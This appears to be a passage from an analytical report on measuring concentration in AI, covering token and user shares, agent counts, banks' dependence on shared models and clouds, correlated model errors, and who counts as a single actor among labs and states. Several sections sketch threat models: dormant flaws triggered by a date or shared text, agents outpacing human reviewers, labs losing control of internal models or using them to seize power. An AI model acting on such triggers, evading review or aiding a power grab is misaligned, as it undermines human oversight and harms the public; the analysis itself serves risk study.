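That ratio isn't stable. Sinolytics, a consultancy, reports that Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February 2026 and later processed more than four times as many tokens. It also reports that free offers, including one from Tencent and one from Nvidia, raised weekly volume by about 150 percent. A developer can therefore gain share for a few weeks by giving its model away.

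Price distorts token shares even without free offers. Sinolytics lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25. If every Chinese token on OpenRouter cost the DeepSeek price and every American token cost the Claude price, Chinese developers' 66 percent share of tokens would account for about 2 percent of spending. Actual prices vary widely within each country, but the calculation shows roughly how far the two shares could diverge.

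The larger problem is that OpenRouter's figures leave out many users. Questions typed into ChatGPT go straight to OpenAI, and people who use Google's own app, companies with direct contracts and people who run open-weight models on their own computers also bypass OpenRouter. Its customers are probably mostly programmers who want to switch easily between models, and they are more likely than most people to choose a cheap one. If OpenRouter carried 5 percent of the world's tokens, its figures would be consistent with a Chinese share of world use anywhere from 3 to 98 percent.

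A two-to-one Chinese lead is very hard to believe when the measure is people instead of tokens. Chinese assistants would need 2.4 billion weekly users to have twice as many as ChatGPT alone, and more if the users of Gemini, Meta AI and Claude were also counted.

### Agents

None of these figures counts agents. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes a future with millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks. Counting them would require deciding how to treat cases such as an agent that starts twenty helpers for an hour, or one that waits overnight for a reply. For catastrophic risk, a sensible count would cover agents running at the same moment with permission to do something hard to reverse, such as moving money or deleting data.

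The number of customers is a poor guide to the number of agents. If each of ChatGPT's 100 million paying users ran one agent for half an hour a day, about 2 million would be running at a typical moment. If each of Anthropic's 11,900 large customers ran 1,000 agents around the clock, 11.9 million would be running.

### Catastrophes that depend on reach

Users are the right thing to count when the concern is mass persuasion, because someone who asks ten times as many questions still has only one vote. A developer that wanted to help a faction take power could make its assistant favour that faction in every conversation. If this persuaded one user in a thousand, an assistant with 1.2 billion users would persuade 1.2 million people. An assistant with 245 million users would have to persuade about one in 200 to reach the same number.

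World totals overstate this power in two ways. Elections and coups happen in particular countries, so a billion users spread over a hundred countries may be too few in any one of them to decide the outcome. People who use more than one assistant can also notice when one of them is slanted. If 60 million people in a country use assistant A, 50 million use assistant B and 30 million use both, only half of A's users and two fifths of B's rely on a single assistant.

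User counts can also miss persuasion. A group that runs an open-weight model to write social media posts may reach millions of people without having any users.

Hidden flaws are a reason to measure concentration by deployed users. All copies of a model have the same parameters, so a flaw in one copy is in every copy. Suppose a model acts dangerously in one task out of a million. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of revealing this. If a billion people then give the model one task a day each, it will act dangerously about 1,000 times a day.

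One advantage of wide use is that a flaw that shows up 1,000 times a day won't stay hidden for long, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can replace every copy at once. A flaw that stays dormant until a date or a widely shared piece of text triggers it is much worse. The harm then depends on how many copies are running at that moment and what they have permission to do, which a company's total number of users doesn't measure. A flaw in Google's Flash-Lite might not exist in Google's Argon, while many unrelated companies may run the same open-weight model and share its flaws.

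Many agents acting at once could also cause harm without any flaw in the model, because nobody can keep track of them. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and employs ten reviewers who can each check 200. The reviewers can check only 0.4 percent of those actions. Doubling the agents halves that share, even if the number of customers stays the same. Gradual loss of human influence also depends more on the work AI does than on how many people use it, so tokens and agents are better measures of that risk than the number of users.

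### A developer with no customers

A developer could have a model that does AI research as well as its best staff, use it only inside the company, and sell nothing. With no outside users, the developer would add nothing to an index of users, and a law that applied only above some number of users wouldn't cover it. Yet the developer could lose control of the model, use it to build a lead large enough to seize power, or have the weights stolen.

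Some real cases come close to this. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, none of which served customers. Epoch AI estimates that a million would be enough to run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. In October, on the day Alphabet announced that the Gemini app had passed a billion users, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive called its strongest frontier model. Google at first gave access only to a group of trusted cyber defenders, so a count of the app's users would have missed Carbon.

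Investors or a government could fund the imaginary developer even if it had no customers. Frontier training is expensive, and a developer with no revenue would struggle to match the spending of Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic's customers weren't covering all of its costs either. It lost about $8 billion in that half-year, excluding $72.4 billion of non-cash accounting charges. A company that already has customers could also keep selling its old models and use the new ones only internally.

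The case rules out counts of people and customers as measures of who could lose control of AI or seize power with it. It is a weaker objection to counts of tokens and agents, because the developer's agents process tokens and may have permission to run experiments or change the company's code. A count that included internal agents and assigned them to the company running them would include this developer. The figures from OpenRouter and Google's APIs omit it because they cover only work for customers.

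### What reach adds once capability is known

If a model can help someone cause a disaster, the number of people with access to it is the $n$ in the misuse formula $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose $p$, each person's chance per year of using the model to cause a catastrophe, is one in ten billion. If only ChatGPT's 100 million paying users had access, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 1 percent. If all 1.2 billion users had access, it would be about 11 percent. Adding the model to the free plan would therefore multiply the risk by about eleven, assuming that free users are as likely as paying ones to misuse it and that the safeguards are the same. If the model can't help with the disaster, $p$ is zero and more users don't add risk.

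The number of users a model has determines how much harm a given capability can do through persuasion, hidden flaws or swarms of agents. User counts are of very little use for measuring the risk that a lab will lose control of an internal model or use it to pull far ahead, since neither requires customers.

Where reach does matter, the useful figure is the number of people or agents with access to a particular model, not the number who use a company's products. A regulator worried about Argon would need to know how many people can use Argon. The Gemini app's billion users are only an upper limit on the number who use Argon through that app.

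## Dependence in downstream sectors

The downstream concentration of an essential activity, such as payments, hospital care, electricity supply or software production, is the share of it that would fail or go wrong together if a single AI model or provider did. Counting a model's users may not capture this dependence. If the software that schedules a hospital's operations sends requests to a model, scheduling stops when the model does, but the count may leave the hospital out because nobody on its staff uses the model directly.

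### Twenty banks on one cloud

Suppose a country has 20 banks of equal size, and each buys software that checks payments for fraud. Eight vendors sell the software, four of them to three banks each and the other four to two banks each. Five vendors, which together serve 13 banks, build on model A. The other three, which serve the remaining 7 banks, build on model B. Both models run on the same cloud.

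| What one counts | Number | HHI | Effective number | Payments exposed to the largest single failure (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 20 | 500 | 20 | 5 |
| Vendors | 8 | 1,300 | 7.7 | 15 |
| Base models | 2 | 5,450 | 1.8 | 65 |
| Clouds | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

If banks can't release payments without the check, a vendor's bad update stops payments at three banks at most, while a cloud failure stops them everywhere.

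The HHI has a precise meaning here. Suppose the holders at one layer fail independently, each with probability $p$ on a given day. The average share of payments that stops is $p$ at every layer, but the variance of that share is

$$p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2 = p(1-p)\times\frac{\text{HHI}}{10{,}000}.$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, the chance that twenty separate systems all fail on the same day is 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. If the twenty banks instead share one cloud with the same failure rate, they all go down together one day in a hundred. A large cloud company is probably more reliable than a bank's own server room, so sharing may well reduce the average loss. But sharing also makes the losses fall on the same day, and a catastrophe is more likely to come from one day of very large losses than from many days of small ones.

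### Outages and shared mistakes

Banks notice an outage within minutes, but a model's mistakes may go undetected. If model A starts approving a new kind of fraud, 13 banks lose money while their systems appear to work normally. Errors are correlated when separate decision-makers make the same mistake in the same case more often than they would by chance. This can happen without a common supplier, for example if two developers trained their models on the same data.

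Substitutability is how easily a component's users can replace it in the time they have. A bank can use any working model to get through an outage, but to protect itself against errors it needs a second model that makes different mistakes. A replacement that works for one bank may not work for all of them. If every bank using model A switched to model B on the same morning, B's load would almost triple.

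### Why firms converge on one algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two fairly mild conditions on the rankings, that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by using whatever the other does, even though both would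 do better if both kept their human evaluators.

In a small example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time, with errors that follow the Mallows model, a standard way of adding noise to a ranking. If both firms use humans, each hires someone worth 1.241 on average. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, it gets 1.277 and its rival drops to 1.229. If the rival switches too, both get 1.236, which is less than when both used humans. This happens because the second firm to choose now uses a ranking with the same mistakes as the first firm's, whereas its own human evaluator would have made independent ones.

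The loss in this case is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem's more worrying implication is that firms can have an incentive to converge on one system even when diversity would serve them better, so competition among banks won't necessarily keep their software diverse.

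### How often models fail together

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure whether several systems fail the same people. They divide the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}.$$

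If three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject the same 0.1 percent. If the true figure is 2 percent, $H$ is 20.

In one experiment, models learned to predict employment, income and health insurance from US census records. In some sets, all the models learned from the same sample of people, while in others each model learned from a separate sample of the same population. Sharing the sample generally raised $H$ but barely changed accuracy, so testing each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed the increase.

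Sharing a base model had mixed effects on whether classifiers failed together. Classifiers of face photographs that built on CLIP, a shared vision model, failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch. Classifiers built on a shared language model failed most uniformly when they left its parameters unchanged, but changing less than 0.1 percent of the parameters reduced the uniformity about as much as retraining all of them. In the bank example, an outage of model A would stop all 13 banks, but the banks wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes, because their five vendors may have adapted the model differently.

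Different language models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

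More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. In the 71-model set, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with only 2.2 points for having the same developer. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. These two models would be counted as independent if concentration were measured by the number of developers.

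Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models that scored résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, around 20 percent got none, as would be expected with five or six independent firms. The 20 percent figure overstates the shared error, because some applicants may have been a poor fit everywhere.

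Newer results suggest that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Some wrong options are tempting and might fool independent experts too. Even so, a bank that checks one model's decisions with several others gets less protection than one would expect from the number of models.

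### What financial authorities have found

Most of the figures on real dependence come from finance. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes a supply chain much like the one in the bank example. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, thinks that generative models would be too expensive for most financial firms to build, so they often have to choose between a supplier's model and none.

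The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey UK financial firms every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, large models that others adapt, made up 17 percent of AI uses. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms reported, and the top three model providers for 44 percent of the model providers. The HHI was therefore at least 1,776 for clouds and 645 for models, and the effective number of providers was at most 5.6 for clouds and 15.5 for models. As in the bank example, the count is lower for clouds than for models.

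In the 2026 survey of UK financial firms, outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 percent in 2024 (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Three suppliers held 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships reported in the survey (凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). About 100 firms completed the survey in full.

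The 53 percent covers only systems with the top importance rating, which made up about 7 percent of all reported systems, down from 16 percent. Top-rated systems from outside suppliers therefore fell from 5.6 to 3.7 percent of the total. But the number of top-rated systems rose, and if the two surveys are comparable, the number from outside suppliers grew by more than half.

Regulators would struggle to use such surveys to fill in the base-model row of the bank table. Only 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77 percent for those they build. Eighty-one percent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The Financial Stability Board also found that some firms describe a supplier's model as "internally developed" after modifying it.

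### How authorities choose critical providers

The Board suggests indicators for four properties of a supplier:

- For criticality, authorities can keep registers of the AI services that firms consider critical.
- For concentration, they can count the critical services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones.
- For substitutability, they can compare the cost and performance of the alternatives.
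- For systemic relevance, they can count the systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI.

In early 2025 the Board collected 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and found little evidence that authorities examine substitutability in depth. This is a serious gap, because a supplier with 60 percent of a market may be less dangerous than one with 20 percent if customers can leave the first in an hour but can't leave the second for a year.

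The UK Treasury designates suppliers to finance as critical third parties if their failure could disrupt many firms at once. The first four were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, they were designated because they are important to many firms and a failure could affect financial stability. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. Oversight covers only specific services to the financial sector, and the government expects the list to stay short.

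Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. That may be reasonable while firms make little critical use of the two companies' models, but a Bank of England consortium with industry is already working on concentration among model providers.

### Costly or catastrophic

The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a fault in one widely used model could affect finance, healthcare and other critical sectors, and notes that there is little research on predicting or mitigating such single points of failure. The earlier *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives the example of attackers who overload a popular AI service and thereby disrupt public infrastructure that relies on it. For such a failure to be catastrophic, more has to go wrong:

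1. A large part of an essential activity stops or goes wrong at the same time.
2. The people who run it have no adequate fallback.
3. The failure lasts longer than the reserves that keep people safe in the meantime.

A rough formula combines these conditions. Let $d$ be the share of the activity that depends on the failed component, $f$ the fraction of that share that a fallback can cover, $T$ the length of the failure and $R$ the time that reserves last. The loss, in days' worth of the activity, is

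$$L = d\,(1-f)\,\max(0,\;T-R).$$

Suppose the twenty banks' cloud fails, manual work can cover 20 percent of payments, and people can manage for a day on cash and credit. By this measure, a six-hour outage causes no loss, but a three-week outage loses 16 days' worth of payments, which is 80 percent of the payments due over the 20 days after the first.

A cloud outage can disrupt many customers at once. For AI models, this danger is mostly still ahead, since the Financial Stability Board found limited use of generative AI in critical functions. In the 2026 UK survey, 80 percent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them much autonomy. The Board cites research by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that links ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variance and trading costs. Markets still function during these outages. A failure that hit banks, hospitals and power companies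 together would be far worse, and measuring each sector separately would miss their dependence on the same cloud.

The premise that downstream sectors **lack a fallback** is weak today. Many organisations still employ people who did the work before AI, and the Board points out that firms can keep open-weight models on their own machines. Form3, a payments processor, runs its services on several clouds at once. But fallbacks decay if nobody uses them. A hospital that stops training schedulers may save money for ten years and then find that nobody can do the job by hand.

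**Duration.** Duration is the hardest condition for an outage to meet, because a provider can usually restart its servers or restore an earlier version of a model. An outage would probably last several weeks only if data centres were destroyed, sabotage also reached the backups, or the supplier refused to restore service. A supplier willing to refuse could extract political concessions just by threatening an outage, so dependence also matters for a seizure of power.

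Hidden errors can last much longer. Suppose a model checks 10 million prescriptions a day and misses a fatal drug interaction in one of every million. Ten people would die each day, or 3,650 a year, and doctors might take a long time to find the pattern. Hospitals could still correct the error long before the death toll approached the scale of a global catastrophe.

Software production is a more plausible route to catastrophe. If a coding model inserts the same security flaw into thousands of programs, withdrawing the model won't remove it. An attacker could later exploit the flaw in power grids and hospitals on the same day, and the obvious fallback might contain it too. The evidence so far suggests that failures will be costly, but a catastrophic one would probably need an attacker, several sectors that share a component, and fallbacks that had already deteriorated.

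### Actors that developer counts miss

Hospitals, banks and regulators all affect how much harm a failure does, but a ranking of frontier developers omits them. Of the nine suppliers that the UK Treasury has designated, only Google is also among the five developers with published estimates of compute use. A hospital with paper records and staff who can work from them protects its patients whatever the developer does. A financial regulator that owns no chips could require all twenty banks to maintain a fallback, which would reduce $L$ even if the cloud remained a monopoly.

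One objection is that this approach identifies far too many actors. A large country has hundreds of hospitals, and each protects mainly its own patients. In the bank example, protection follows the sum rule. If 18 of the 20 banks have a working fallback, 90 percent of payments continue whatever the other two do. No single bank is decisive unless the others settle their payments through it.

The objection holds for most banks and hospitals, but not for the suppliers they share or for the regulator. The cloud company can stop all payments, the developer of model A can stop 65 percent of them, and the regulator can make every bank prepare. The developer of model B is also decisive only if the country could not cope without the other 35 percent.

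## Lab, company or state as one actor

Frontier AI appears much more concentrated when measured by country than by developer. By Akimitsu's figures, the frontier models released in 2025 came from an effective number of 20 developers (HHI about 490) but 2.5 countries (HHI about 4,040). Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. On the partial figures for 2026, the effective number of countries is 1.8.

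Treating developers in the same country as one holder adds at least 3,550 of the country index's 4,040 points. The developers' separate shares account for at most 490. The index is therefore informative only if developers in the same country act together.

Both indices count a minor model as heavily as the best one, so counting only developers near the frontier is more useful. In April 2026, four American and three Chinese developers were within nine months of the leader. Weighted equally, they give an effective number of 7 by developer and just under 2 by country. Only the four American developers were within three months, so a three-month window gives an effective number of 1 by country. The country figure was 1.6 in late October, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot were all at or near the frontier, and was back to 1 by December 3.

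### Four tests

For a given decision, two bodies are one actor if the same person or group can make both of them act, or both of them stop, in the time the catastrophe allows. Four tests help to establish this:

- Common ownership: does one owner have enough votes in both bodies to choose their leaders?
- Shared command: does one executive or board give orders to both?
- Vital input: can one body cut off something the other can't quickly replace?
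- One government: can the same state compel both?

Shared command is the strongest test, since it is close to the definition of a single actor. Ownership matters only if it gives the owner command. Control of a vital input is a weaker test, because a compute provider that can switch off a lab's chips can stop a training run but can't order one. The provider is then an additional actor that can prevent a catastrophe the lab could cause. A government may be able to both stop and order training runs, but often only after months of legal argument.

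| Pair | Common ownership | Shared command | Vital input | One government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | Full | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Anthropic and Google | 13.4 percent, without votes | No | In part | Yes |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | None known | No | Yes, after notice | Yes |
| Moonshot and Z.ai | Some shared investors | None known | None known | Yes |

Google and DeepMind are easy to count as one actor because Google owns DeepMind, appoints its leaders and supplies its chips. DeepMind's headquarters are in London, so it is also subject to British law, which would matter if Britain and the United States wanted different things from it. Counting the two as one actor doesn't mean that DeepMind can use all of Google's chips.

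### Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon then held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. Seven suppliers and other technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC, bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the offering. All these shares are Class N, which carry the same right to profits as ordinary shares but no vote unless the law requires one. Amazon and Google therefore have a large interest in Anthropic's success but no say in choosing its directors.

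At the end of 2025, DeepMind and Anthropic had about 26 and 19 percent of the compute used by the five leading developers. Treating Google and Anthropic as one actor would raise the HHI for that compute from about 2,220 to 3,220 and lower the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 3.1. Adding only 13.4 percent of the increase, to match Google's stake in Anthropic, could make sense for measuring profits, but not control, because the stake carries no votes.

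Suppliers have more power through their contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic must pay each supplier even if it doesn't use the capacity: $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. Anthropic can leave these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). These terms make it expensive for Anthropic to stop buying compute, which is a reason to doubt that it would slow down alone, but they don't let a supplier decide what Anthropic trains.

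The same three companies can also affect Anthropic's sales. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, notes that all three sell Claude through their clouds alongside their own competing models, and that Anthropic pays cloud fees on nearly half of its sales. A supplier that wanted to hurt Anthropic could therefore restrict both its compute and its sales. But Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips and manages them as one pool, so losing one supplier would probably slow it a lot but not stop it.

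Outside financing gives investors less influence over Anthropic since its share offering. Google had promised up to $20 billion in further financing if Anthropic met conditions on compute contracts and revenue, and half of that remains. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, so it could pay that year's bills without Google's remaining $10 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent. Broadcom is now also a shareholder, but it still has no control over Anthropic's research.

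Anyone applying these tests across the whole industry will struggle to find all the ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. The network company Akamai reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. Developers that haven't filed to go public disclose much less.

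### A landlord that is also a rival

SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres, rents much of their capacity to Anthropic, and develops the competing Grok models. According to Zinner's account of the October filing, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the company might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

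Musk has also claimed a broader power, writing in a post that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). It is unclear whether the contract grants this right. If it does, SpaceX could in effect judge whether its competitor was safe enough to continue.

If SpaceX gave 90 days' notice just after Anthropic began a 100-day training run, the run would be 90 percent complete when Anthropic had to return the chips. SpaceX could instead cut the power at once and argue about the contract afterwards, but that would be costly. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that such rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's income. Anthropic and SpaceX are best counted as two developers, with SpaceX also counted among those who could interrupt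 Anthropic's work.

### Chinese developers under Chinese law

Moonshot and Z.ai clearly pass the test of being under one government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its rules on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require developers to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The state can therefore stop a Chinese chatbot from reaching Chinese users, and can probably obtain a model's weights.

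These powers don't give the state day-to-day control. The 2023 rules exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a lab used only internally. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba also publish models that compete for the same customers, which is hard to explain if one office directs all three. Epoch AI similarly notes that its "China" category for hardware groups purchases by Chinese companies and does not mean that the government owns the chips.

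Whether to count these developers as one therefore depends on the decision the count is meant to inform. If the aim is to prevent the release of open weights, a count of one is reasonable, because Beijing could forbid it for all of them. If the worry is that a lab loses control of a model during training, it makes more sense to count the labs separately, because each has its own engineers and can make its own mistakes. Beijing might learn of the loss of control only after it had happened.

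### Who gives the orders inside a firm

Counting a firm as one actor assumes that someone can make decisions for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusually complicated division of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three. A single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote for those three, and ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9 percent.

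The HHI is misleading for this vote. If the ordinary shares were spread among a great many small holders, the index would be about 2,510 and the effective number 4. Yet the founders win every vote decided by simple majority, leaving the other shareholders powerless.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that when most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public's votes, so power passes to ordinary shareholders. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

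The chief executive, Dario Amodei, can presumably order a model to be trained or released, subject to the board. Four of the seven directors could block a release. If the four sitting trustees decide by majority, three of them could choose most of the board, though one of the seats they fill needs further approval. Four founders could control the choice of the remaining directors. The number of people who matter is therefore one if the question is who can give an order, four if it is who can block one, and three if it is who can replace most of the board.

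Formal powers may also fail in practice, since a board needs engineers to train models. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the board took him back within a week of firing him.

The firm is still a sensible unit for training, which takes thousands of chips and many people who follow the same instructions. It is a poor unit for theft, because an employee can copy the weights onto a drive without anyone's approval. The number of potential leakers inside a firm depends on how many people have access to the weights.

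### What the Pentagon could and could not do

A dispute between Anthropic and the US military tested how far a government can command a developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

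*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In other words, the Pentagon worried that it did not fully control a model it was using. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

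The government and Anthropic were plainly two actors on the military's use of Claude, because they went to court over whether Anthropic had to obey. The sanction was also limited, since a customer that refuses to buy from a lab can reduce its revenue but can't tell it what to train. Anthropic completed a very large share offering within two months of the appeals ruling.

The government could use stronger tools in an emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to put defence orders ahead of others, though it is unclear whether the president could also order a lab to train a particular model or remove its safeguards. The Pentagon case is therefore good evidence about ordinary politics, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a war.

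The dispute also raises a problem for anyone who counts each state as one actor. Two federal courts reached opposite results on closely related designations, and the company used one branch of government to resist another. If a lab must pass the test of shared command to count as one actor, a state should have to pass it too.

### The case for counting two states

The simplest argument for counting each state as one actor is that two states dominate frontier AI. Chinese and American organisations released 90 percent of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, and about 82 percent of AI compute was in the two countries. States also have police, armies and the power to close a company, so a lab that refuses a government's request can't stop the state from seizing its servers by force.

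A state can act as a single actor when the action is simple enough. According to Akimitsu, China began requiring licences in 2023 to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in 2024 banned exports of both to the United States. Many producers and traders had to follow each decision. Export bans on chips work similarly, and a ban on large training runs might too.

The best reply is that a government with the power to stop a training run won't necessarily do so, and can't if it doesn't know about the run. In April 2026, the four developers closest to the frontier were all American, and each had reason to fear that the other three would get ahead, a rivalry that a count of two leaves out.

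A count of two states is also too low for some kinds of prevention. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no developers near the frontier, but either could slow the growth of compute. Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the only company that makes the scanners used to print them is in the Netherlands.

### The case for counting firms

Firms choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Their safety practices and bugs differ, so each firm is a separate source of accidents. Counting firms also requires fewer guesses about politics than counting states, because one can observe a firm's releases but not what a president would do in a crisis.

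A count of firms may become inaccurate when it matters most. If AI became clearly decisive for national power, governments would have a strong reason to take over the leading labs, and five developers could become one within weeks. A firm count also overstates the independence of labs that rent computing power from the same cloud provider or answer to the same regulator.

The case for treating firms as the actors seems stronger for accidents and careless releases, since these can happen before any government reacts. The case for treating states as the actors is stronger for war and for a seizure of power that would require an army. A leading lab's attempt to seize power falls between the two, because its success depends on whether the state notices and resists in time. Analysts should count the lab and the state separately in that case, even if they would normally treat the lab as subordinate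 to the state.

### National and allied projects

A merged national project would put all of a country's frontier developers under one command. The table applies this kind of merger to Akimitsu's 2025 releases and to the seven developers within nine months of the leader in April 2026. The allied project in the table includes every developer outside China.

| Arrangement | Developers near the frontier | HHI by developer | HHI by country or bloc |
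|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 7 | 490 | 4,040 |
| One American project | 4 | 1,720–2,210 | 4,040 |
| One American and one Chinese project | 2 | about 4,040 | 4,040 |
| One allied project | 4 | 2,690–3,180 | about 5,010 |

The developer index is a range when the Chinese firms are counted separately, because their individual shares aren't known. An American project would lower the effective number of developers from 20 to about 5 but leave the country index unchanged, so someone who tracked only countries would miss the change in control. The index by compute use would change even more, from about 2,220 to 10,000, because all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates are American.

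An allied project changes the country index only if the allies act as one. Suppose five governments fund a joint laboratory and each can veto a training run. The laboratory counts as one actor that could cause an accident, because its staff run a single programme. The governments count as five actors that could prevent an accident, because any of them can stop a run. If the laboratory's director could proceed without their approval, none of the governments would count as able to prevent one.

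What a merger combines matters as much as who joins it. If a project pools only safety research, each lab can still train what it likes, so every count stays the same. If a national project takes over the labs but continues to rent their chips, it would depend on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would own much of the hardware unless the government also took control of the data centres.

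## Whether more developers mean more risk

Merging labs into a national project reduces the number of developers but not necessarily the risk. Economists and AI researchers have modelled races between developers and reached different conclusions about the effect of an extra one. They differ mostly over what the newcomer adds. It may bring its own chips or take a share of its rivals', and it may be a new source of accidents or just another competitor for the same prize.

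### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level.

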